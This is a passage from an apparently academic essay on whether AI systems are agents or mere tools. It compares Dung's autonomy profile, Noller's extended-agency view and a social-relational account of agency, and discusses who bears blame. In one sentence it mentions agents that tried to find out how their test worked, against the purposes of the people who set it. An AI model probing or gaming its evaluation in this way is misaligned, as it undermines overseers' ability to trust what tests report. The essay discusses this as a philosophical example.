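| Efficacy | Changing the world without anyone's help | None, since it only produces text | Low, since its world is virtual | High |
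| Planning | A learned sensitivity to what actions make possible later | Depends on its training | Yes | None |
| Intentionality | Acting for reasons that it can reflect on | Doubtful | Doubtful | None |

A profile like this makes it easier to see which features matter for which conclusion. The missile scores high only on efficacy, and that is enough to make it dangerous. People with locked-in syndrome, who can move only their eyes, lack efficacy but score high on everything else. They can be responsible for their decisions, and they certainly have moral standing.

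The drawback of a profile is that it gives no overall verdict, so a court or regulator that needs a yes or no has to decide how much each dimension counts. The measure of autonomy is also rather crude at the lower end. Dung's example of a mere tool is a television, which does nothing until someone switches it on. An agent that works for a week after a single instruction also needs someone to start it, yet it is far more independent than a television.

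The dimensions also take some account of the designer. Dung says that a system is highly autonomous only if it relies more on learning than on built-in knowledge, because otherwise its designer still largely controls what it does. This role for the designer is more defensible than the one in the mere-tool argument, because it depends on how much of the system's behaviour she fixed in advance. A system can therefore score well even if she built every part of it.

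#### Extended human agency

In *Extended human agency*, Noller (2024) describes AI as an extension of what people do, and rejects both the view that it is just a tool and the view that it is like a human being. A text published online may become training data, and it brings the writer's meanings and purposes with it. Other people then use the trained network for their own purposes. Glasses also extend what their wearer can do, but Noller thinks people are more deeply involved in AI because they contribute to the data it works with.

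If a network's behaviour depends on the people who wrote its data and the people who use it, they may share some responsibility with its developers. The mere-tool argument tends to leave these people out. Recognising their part also discourages us from blaming a machine as though it had acted alone.

The description of an AI system as an extension of people's agency is hard to apply when the system does something none of those people wanted. The agents that tried to find out how their test worked were not extending the purposes of the people who set it. If we said they were extending the purposes of the countless people whose writing they learned from, some of whom presumably wrote about cheating, then almost anything an AI system did would extend somebody's agency, and the description would no longer help us tell a system that serves people from one that has gone wrong.

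#### Agency as a social relation

In *Agents without Agency*, Timaite and Castelle (2025) describe agency as something people attribute to one another, and sometimes to things, in particular social settings. They deny that it is a property a system can have more or less of. If they are right, Dung's profile measures something other than agency.

Anthropologists and sociologists have studied when people regard someone or something as an agent. In Samoan, for example, the grammar can indicate whether speakers regard someone as an agent. Languages of this type mark "the boy" differently in "the boy threw the rock" and "the boy fell". In one study, some people came to see a chatbot as an agent after talking to it, and others did not.

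Their account is most useful on blame. They point out that companies may benefit from persuading the public that their products act on their own, because blame can then fall on an opaque neural network instead of the people who built and sold it. This is a point in favour of the mere-tool view. People who insist that a system is only a tool may mainly want to stop its makers from shifting blame onto it, and they can hold the makers responsible without claiming that the system pursues nothing.

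Calling an AI system a mere tool is less useful for predicting what the system will do than for predicting how people will respond to it. Whether people treat a chatbot as an agent affects how much they trust it and whom they sue when it harms them. But a homing missile would still turn towards its target even if everyone agreed that it was not an agent.
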